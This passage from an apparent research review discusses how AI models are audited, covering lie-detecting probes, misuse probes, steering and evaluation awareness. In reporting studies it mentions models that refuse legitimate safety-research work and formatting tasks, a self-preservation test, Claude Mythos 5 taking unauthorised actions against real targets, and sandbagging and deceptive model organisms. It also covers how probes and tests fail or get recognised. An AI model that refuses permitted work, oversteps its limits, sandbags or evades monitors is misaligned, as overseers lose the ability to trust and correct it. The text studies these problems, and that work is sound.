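The test also worked on faults that nobody had planted. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the parameters change, the model reached 64% of the score it got with no such limit. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. However, the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

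### A clinical comparison

Queries alone can work well when the target is simpler, such as a medical prediction model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

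Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, but neither contained a planted flaw. The comparison therefore shows only whether the weights helped the auditor describe what the networks computed. The weights helped only slightly, as the auditor's descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not.

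This provides little evidence about language models, because an auditor cannot systematically vary every possible conversation as it can 25 inputs. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the auditors knew. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it the relevant readings. The AuditBench agent had to form its own hypothesis and choose questions to test it. A vague clue from a model's activations is much more useful to an auditor choosing between two answers than to one that has to consider almost any possibility.

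How well white-box tools perform depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They planted each habit by several methods and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often whichever method they used. The white-box tools still performed very differently from one version to another.

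One method mixed the habit into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, and it often produced models that were harder to interpret. Another method trained models to imitate the answers of an altered model, which passed on its habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in these imitators 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Many auditing games may therefore overstate how well white-box tools work.

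Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early version of their experiment. They trained two sets of models almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools were unrealistically effective on one set. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation. But adding unrelated data does not reliably fix the problem. When Szablewski and colleagues compared models trained with and without it, activation oracles did worse on the mixed version in two cases, better in two and about the same in four.

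Artificially training a behaviour into a model can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that this training can damage the model's general abilities. They retrained 80 published models by a gentler method that preserved more of them. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of medical models with planted biases, racial bias was more apparent in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but gender bias was less apparent in models that had kept more conversational ability.

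Nobody can correct the published success rates by assuming that planted behaviours are always too easy to find. It is safer to conclude that a tool's score on models made in one way is weak evidence of its score on models made in another. Real faults, which arise over months of varied training, may differ from all the planted ones.

### From planted flaws to behaviour in use

Auditors in an auditing game are judged on whether they find the planted flaw, not on how well they predict the model's behaviour after release. An auditor can correctly report that a model flatters its users without predicting whether it will do so in 1% of conversations or 30%.

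Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces and the auditors know there is something to find. They may also be harder to find, because researchers train many of these models to deny their behaviour and a red team may add decoys. Taylor and colleagues note that their models sandbagged without reasoning about it, whereas a model that sandbags without being trained to might reveal its plan in its chain of thought.

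Most games also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the auditor faces no penalty for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Auditors did poorly when researchers included clean models. The blue team in the sandbagging game at first suspected all three honest models, and GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on unaltered clinical models.

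False alarms matter more when serious flaws are rare. Suppose a method flags 60% of models with a certain flaw and 20% of those without it. In a game where half the models have the flaw, 75% of the flags are correct. If only one in 20 real models has the flaw, the figure falls to about 14%.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether success in these games carries over to natural behaviour. They looked for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

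Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in plain language. All three had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviour, but none improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after another AI spent a night trying to find better ways to use the tools. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so bias against the tools is an unlikely explanation.

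The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. An auditor who wants to discover an unknown behaviour may not need that link, so the tools could still help in a search. The test also excluded steering and other interventions, because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

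## Whether probes and steering still work outside the test

A reading from inside a model can help predict its behaviour only if it means roughly the same thing on new inputs as on those used to develop it. Probes for lying have often failed on kinds of lies that differed from the ones they were developed on. Probes for misuse have done better, but only after Google redesigned them for the long inputs that real users send. Steering can reveal biases that a simple black-box test misses, and researchers also use it to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. So far, researchers have mostly checked steering against other laboratory results.

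### How a probe raises an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the usual way to build a probe. Researchers collect texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run the model on each text and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle. This gives a long list of numbers, *x*, for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe has a matching list of weights, *w*. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and averages over the *n* tokens in the text:

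score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Training adjusts *w* until harmful texts tend to score high and harmless ones low.

The probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. A common method is to score a set of harmless conversations and choose the threshold that only 1% of them exceed. But this false-alarm rate holds only for conversations like those in the set. If real users write longer messages or discuss other subjects, their harmless conversations may score higher and set off more false alarms.

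Suppose the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of deceptive conversations follow the same curve around a mean of 4. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless conversations and 95% of the deceptive ones. If every score is 0.5 higher in real use, the same threshold flags 3.4% of the harmless conversations, so 100,000 of them produce about 3,400 false alarms instead of 1,000.

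The probe in this example ranks deceptive conversations above harmless ones exactly as well as before. Researchers often report only how well a probe ranks texts, so they would miss the problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that this matters when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe. Checking the ranking missed most of the updates that damaged the probe. Measuring the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold, on harmless prompts from a trusted source, caught most of them. A general check for changes in the activations also caught most of them, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

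### Lies of a different kind

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. They trained it on pairs of prompts that contrasted honesty with dishonesty. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the same probe caught 73.2%.

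Cooney and colleagues then tested whether lie detectors work on lies that arise in different ways. They compared four detectors:

- the 2025 probe
- a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which they trained on conversations that end by asking the model whether it lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions
- a language model that reads the chain of thought

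In the first test, the researchers used system prompts to make 31 models lie about trivia. They kept only questions a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that its false answers were lies rather than mistakes. The second test used 13 models the researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations or underperforming on maths questions in English. They asked each model directly about its behaviour and added control questions it had no reason to lie about.

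Detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. On trivia lies, the two probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, the new probe fell to 0.65, and the older probe and the classifier fell to about 0.5. The language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82.

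That last score is partly an artefact. To be sure that a trained model was lying and had not come to believe its own denials, Cooney and colleagues required its chain of thought to show the hidden belief. This favours a detector that reads the chain of thought. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires some way to detect the lie.

The same problem affects earlier results. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny that it flatters users may have learned to give that answer without believing it is false, so a lie detector that finds no lie may be right.

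The fall in accuracy may also have more than one cause. The first test used trivia questions and the second used questions about the model's own behaviour, so the subject changed along with the origin of the lie. But an auditor would face both changes, since the lies that matter most in an audit are those a model tells about itself. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

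A probe may also detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. If most of the dishonest examples involved playing a character, the probe could learn to detect role-play instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on characters who contradict the facts and notes that the probes differ mainly in their training data.

Some probes keep working when conditions change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies a simpler fault, in which a model loses track of which obligation in a text belongs to which party. The researchers trained a probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models. When two changes were combined, it did so on five of the six. This is evidence of incremental validity, because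 the probe beat a measure that does not require white-box access. It may help that the right answer is in the text, so the researchers could label every error with certainty, which nobody can do for lies.

### Probes on real traffic

Google DeepMind built its Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short attacks, conversations with several turns, and harmless requests that resemble attacks. They left out long inputs because training on them was more than ten times as expensive and gave similar results. They set the thresholds using separate short prompts, and treated false alarms on ordinary requests as the worst kind of error. The final test included long inputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

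Earlier kinds of probe did badly on long inputs. One likely reason is that some averaged their scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and everything else scores −1. In a text of 200 tokens the average is 2, but in a text of 10,000 tokens it is −0.94, and the probe misses the attack. Another design, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. One of the new designs uses the highest score from any single token, so harmless text around an attack cannot lower it.

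Kramár and colleagues found that the best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of prompts for which the probe's classifications were least certain, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into Gemini. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns still caused problems for the new designs, and attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences succeeded about as often as before.

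This is better evidence about real use than the studies of lying, because the harmless test data included real user traffic. The false-alarm rate is therefore more trustworthy than the detection rate, which depends on how closely the collected attacks resemble future ones. Because these probes classify what users ask for, they could help an auditor forecast how often people will attempt cyberattacks with a model, but not how often the model will deceive someone without being asked to.

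### Steering as a test for bias

Unlike a probe, steering can show whether a concept affects what the model does. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. The paper simulates criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis with small models whose weights are public.

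To find a direction for gender, Cyberey and colleagues ran each model on sentences that reflect gender stereotypes. They compared the average activations for feminine and masculine sentences, giving more weight to sentences that the model itself associated strongly with one gender. They then removed any mention of gender from each test case and replaced the activations *h* at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*.

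Here *v* is the gender direction, and *u* is the same direction scaled to length one. The first step removes the gender signal already in the activations, which *ρ* measures. The second step adds back an amount set by *λ*, which runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. If the model's decisions don't depend on gender, its output should stay about the same as *λ* changes. Cyberey and colleagues fitted a straight line to the outputs and used its slope as the bias score.

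For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues used a black-box test that stated each loan applicant's gender. In this test, Llama 3.1 predicted bad credit for men and women at rates less than one percentage point apart. Steering gave a gap of about five points in favour of women. A steered model might behave in ways that no real application would cause, so they looked for the same bias with ordinary text. They left gender out of the applications and added first names that, according to US birth records, are given almost exclusively to one sex.

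| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

The figures are percentage points, and a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women. The second steering direction came from a different set of texts. For Llama, the names produced almost as large a gap as steering did. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, stating the applicant's gender suggested a bias against women, while the names and both steering directions suggested the opposite.

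Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering had disturbed other parts of the decision. For each model, they estimated what share of the variation in its predictions came from each of the five most important other facts, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07.

This is good evidence that steering found a real bias in credit scoring, but weaker evidence of how large that bias is in use. When Cyberey and colleagues included all names given at least 90% of the time to one sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. A bank whose applicants have a normal mix of names would probably see a smaller gap than steering suggests. The check with names required only black-box access, so a black-box auditor who had thought of it would have found the bias too.

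The largest effect in the study is also the least certain. In the simulated trials, the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English. Changing the dialect raised the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a legal model, by 2.9 points. Steering towards the concept of a Black speaker gave a score of 19.7 with one steering direction and 4.6 with another. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the two scores differ because the directions came from different layers. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the gap was 14.7 points the opposite way. These numbers are too far apart to help an auditor forecast conviction rates.

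### How often models suspect a test

Researchers also use steering to deal with evaluation awareness, which has become very common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening in UK AISI's pre-release tests. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

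A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to use internal readings to measure how much awareness of the test affected Mythos 5.2's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and another model scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of the test shaped the audited model's choices. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

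cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about what the awareness did. If it shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, a reader needs to know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that awareness can make a test either overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. The 43% alone therefore does not tell an auditor which way to correct a forecast.

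The true rates could be higher. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. In UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

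### Suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can suppress evaluation awareness by finding and removing the direction that represents it in the model's activations. To find this direction, they can run the model on transcripts it should recognise as tests and on transcripts from ordinary use, then subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. They then repeat the safety test with the direction removed, much as Cyberey and colleagues did for gender. If the model misbehaves more often, evaluation awareness was probably making the original result look too good.

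*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method in a test of whether models favour their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the rate of self-preservation almost unchanged, while steering the model to be more suspicious cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suspicion can therefore improve this model's behaviour, but there was little sign that it had done so in the original test. Phrases that indicate awareness appeared at a rate of only 0.8% before steering, so there may have been little to suppress.

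The question is more pressing for Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed awareness of being tested in 42.6% of cases and self-preservation in only 12.7%. The study had no steering results for that model, so the low rate could be genuine or a response to the test. White-box access would help an outside auditor interpret a good score in a case like this.

Even with access, steering results can be hard to interpret, because changing a model's activations can damage it, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations by the same amount in random directions. If the random changes cause as much misbehaviour as suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, the suppression result is not evidence about the effect of that awareness.

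A random direction is a weak control, however, because it probably doesn't represent any particular concept in the model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) shows why auditors should also try directions for related concepts. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, steering towards sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did. If sycophancy and evaluation awareness overlap inside the model, suppressing awareness may also make the model less sycophantic, and either change could explain a difference in its behaviour.

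Auditors may not need steering if they can persuade the model that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested this on a model trained to produce a marker whenever it suspected a test. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and prompts generally worked better than steering. A line saying that the model was in deployment was much less effective, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. However, the marker may not capture all of the model's evaluation awareness, and a more capable model might treat such a reassurance as a sign of a test.

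### Whether a steered model is still the same model

Developers don't release the steered model. Steering may produce activations that no real conversation could, and strong steering can make a model's output random. On this view, a misbehaviour rate measured under steering describes a system that nobody will use.

One reply is that a model that believes it is being tested is also in a different state from the one most users will encounter. If suspicion is rare in real use, suppressing it could bring the model closer to its normal state. Auditors can partly check this by measuring whether steering affects the model's general abilities or its behaviour on unrelated tasks, as Cyberey and colleagues did for credit decisions. With production data, they could also compare activations under steering with those in real conversations.

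Steering could also remove too much suspicion, because models sometimes suspect a test in real use as well. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI study of six models, the rate of stated suspicion in real use was 4.6% to 23.5%. An auditor who removes all suspicion would be testing a model that is less suspicious than the released one.

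Steering therefore makes more sense as a sensitivity test than as a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and the rate stays near 2% whether the auditor suppresses or increases the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is then unlikely to be a major source of error. If the rate rises to 10% when the auditor suppresses suspicion, the forecast should allow for a rate that high in use, but the auditor has no reason to expect it.

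A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also a poor reason to discount its misbehaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets during a UK AISI test. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are deployed. It recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

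### Making the test look real

Instead of changing the model, evaluators can make the test harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

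Souly and colleagues started from Petri, the automated auditing tool also used in AuditBench, in which one language model simulates both the user and the results of the target's actions. On its own, that model often produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and the way it manages information.

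To check the result, they collected records of their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and reran the tasks in the simulator. This let them separate suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task. They then asked the models which of two transcripts came from a test, or showed them one transcript and asked whether it did.

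On everyday tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best of them, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The new simulator also made transcripts of sabotage tests more realistic than the original Petri did, and Sonnet 4.5 picked the Petri transcript as the more test-like in 74% of comparisons. But the models could still reliably tell the new transcripts from real ones, and their reasoning often referred to the sensitive, high-stakes nature of the task.

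Better simulation cannot easily remove this second source of suspicion, because few deployed models currently do such work. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not always matter. If a model does the same sensitive tasks after release, those tasks would make it suspicious there too, and the test would still represent real use. This argument is reasonable if the tasks are about as common in deployment as in the test. It is less useful for predicting what a model will do once such work has become routine and no longer looks like a test.

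None of the models sabotaged the research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and judged every case in it a false alarm. When they could reason first, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but this figure is not comparable because Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. With only black-box access to all four models, they would have had much less evidence on whether to trust the finding of no sabotage.

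The clean result does not show that the model would never sabotage research, since it might do so only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. UK AISI had the same problem with two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither began sabotage on its own, but the institute could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour.

Another finding from the case study has some support from real use. In the simulations, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when it would make models less autonomous. Sonnet 4.5 then refused to help the institute's own staff format text that described the test scenarios. In another project, it at first refused to help edit transcripts so that models would say they were in deployment. After a researcher wrote an explanation of why the work mattered, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help, but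 Opus 4.5 still refused. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals also happened outside the simulator.

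## How much results change between test conditions and real use

A model's scores can change with the conditions even when it does not detect that it is being tested. Studies measure this distribution shift directly by keeping the model fixed and varying the conditions. In one large study of language models, changing only the answer format moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points, and changing the software around the models made some look safer and others less safe. But most such studies compare one laboratory condition with another. Few compare test results with real use, and one of the clearest examples involves a much simpler model used in hospitals.

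### A sepsis warning system

Epic, which makes hospital records software, developed a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

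*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays studied. The area under the curve was only 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the patients who did.

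A change of patients may not explain the whole gap, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The area under the curve also rose to 0.80 when they included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, but scores recorded after onset can't predict it. Anyone who checks a forecast of a language model's behaviour also has to decide when to measure the outcome.

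Wong and colleagues needed only the model's scores and the hospital's records, which amounts to black-box access plus production data. Outside researchers have rarely had both for a language model.

### The same model inside different software

Companies often put a language model inside an agent wrapper, or scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or divides up its work. Most safety benchmarks test the model without one. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models from February 2026 the same questions in four set-ups:

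- direct: a single request to the model
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator
- critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once
- map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third measures sycophancy towards users who express an opinion. The fourth mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model loses points for refusing too much or too little.

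Across 60,112 responses, the average safety score was 75.9% with direct requests. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Direct score | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
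| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

The changes are in percentage points, and a positive number means a safer score. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, because Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama much less. That average would hardly help an auditor correct a particular model's score.

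Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split one up, the answer options usually didn't reach the calls working on the parts. Those calls answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice. When Gringras gave every call the options on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss and three other models recovered 40–66%, but Llama recovered none.

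Results also depend on the details of the software. LangChain, a widely used framework, has a version of map-reduce that shows every call the original question. DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions fell 4 points with this version and 28 with Gringras's. An auditor therefore needs to test the wrapper that the developer will use, since another wrapper of the same general design may behave differently.

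The critic also cut average accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Further tests suggest this happened because strict instructions to look for bias made models more likely to reply that the answer could not be determined.

Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. On a separate set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right in 30.9% of cases, but the average score moved by less than a point. A forecast based on direct requests would have been roughly right about the overall error rate but often wrong about which questions the model would miss.

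### Answer formats

To study format separately, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two versions, one with answer options and one without.

| Test | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Gap in points | Rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | 1.4 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | 1.4 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | about 7 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | 1.6 |

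The last column gives the relative error an auditor would make by using the failure rate in one format to forecast the rate in the other. By this measure, social bias changed the most, although its gap in percentage points is the smallest. The models failed 5.7% of the multiple-choice questions on bias and 0.8% of the open-ended ones. The 0.8% reflects only about five failures in 600 responses, so the sevenfold difference is imprecise. Still, a gap of a few percentage points can mean a large relative error in forecasting a rare failure.

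The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple-choice answers (57.1% vs. 42.1%) but less often in open-ended answers (60.0% vs. 75.0%). Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is far too wide to justify basing a release decision on such a score.

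These gaps may not come entirely from the models' behaviour. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras found no sign of lenient judging in a small automated check, but acknowledges that blind rescoring by people would be a stronger test. Elsewhere in the study, detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped to build the test software. Excluding it reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

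Gringras's results show that safety scores depend on the test conditions, but they include no rate from real use, so they can't show which condition best predicts real use. They also don't show whether access to internals would have revealed the differences. Researchers could test this by taking internal readings during direct requests and checking whether the readings predict which models become more sycophantic inside a wrapper. For now, details of the deployed software are probably more useful than the weights, because an auditor who knows which wrapper and instructions the developer will use can test the model inside them with only black-box access.

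### The user's circumstances

The same answer can be safe for one user and harmful to another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied this with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based their questions on Reddit posts and asked professionals in both fields to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, depending on factors such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for the invented clients.

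For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and on both health and finance. For clients of medium vulnerability, the ratings were about a point lower on health and about the same on finance. The generic rating was, if anything, too cautious for the least vulnerable clients. If one user in ten were highly vulnerable and the answers scored 5 for everyone else, the average would still be 4.8, so someone who saw only the average could easily miss the problem.

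Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get safer advice by describing their circumstances, adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. Safety ratings of advice to highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings given without considering the client's profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

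Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is more believable because it was the same for every model and both subjects.

In the first experiment, the answers were identical and only the standard for judging them changed, so an auditor could predict the model's words perfectly and still misjudge the harm. Access to weights or activations would not reveal circumstances the user never mentioned. Production data would often lack this information too, since a conversation record may not include the user's debts or illnesses, or whether the user followed the advice.

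### Field evidence for the evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites several studies as evidence of the evaluation gap. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but this did not show up in their benchmark scores. However, the researchers found the errors through further tests, not by observing real users.

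Some of the other evidence is about usefulness, not safety. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it made them more productive.

The largest study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, appears to offer direct evidence from real use. Bengio and colleagues say it found that models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study is by Hippocratic AI, a company whose agent talks to patients about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters but does not diagnose them.

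Hippocratic AI engaged 6,234 US nurses and physicians to evaluate about 307,000 calls with four successive versions of its agent. The company's nurses reviewed flagged errors, and physicians settled any that needed a further decision. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00% in the latest version.

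However, the calls were probably tests rather than conversations with patients. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the company describes more than 500,000 "structured test calls" in which clinicians spoke to the agent as they would to a real patient. These calls are more realistic than exam questions, but the clinicians may not behave like patients who are ill, confused or in a hurry.

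The study also compares different versions of the agent, whereas measuring distribution shift would mean comparing the same version under different conditions. Its abstract gives no benchmark scores to compare with the results of the calls. The study is therefore evidence that the agent improved on the company's own test, but it provides little evidence of how much results differ between testing and use.

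The company may have the data for a better comparison. Its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), wrote in an announcement that the testing method allowed over 95% of patient calls to run "on auto-pilot". If reviewers applied the same standards to a sample of those calls and to test calls with the same version, the difference in error rates would directly measure how much results change between testing and real use.

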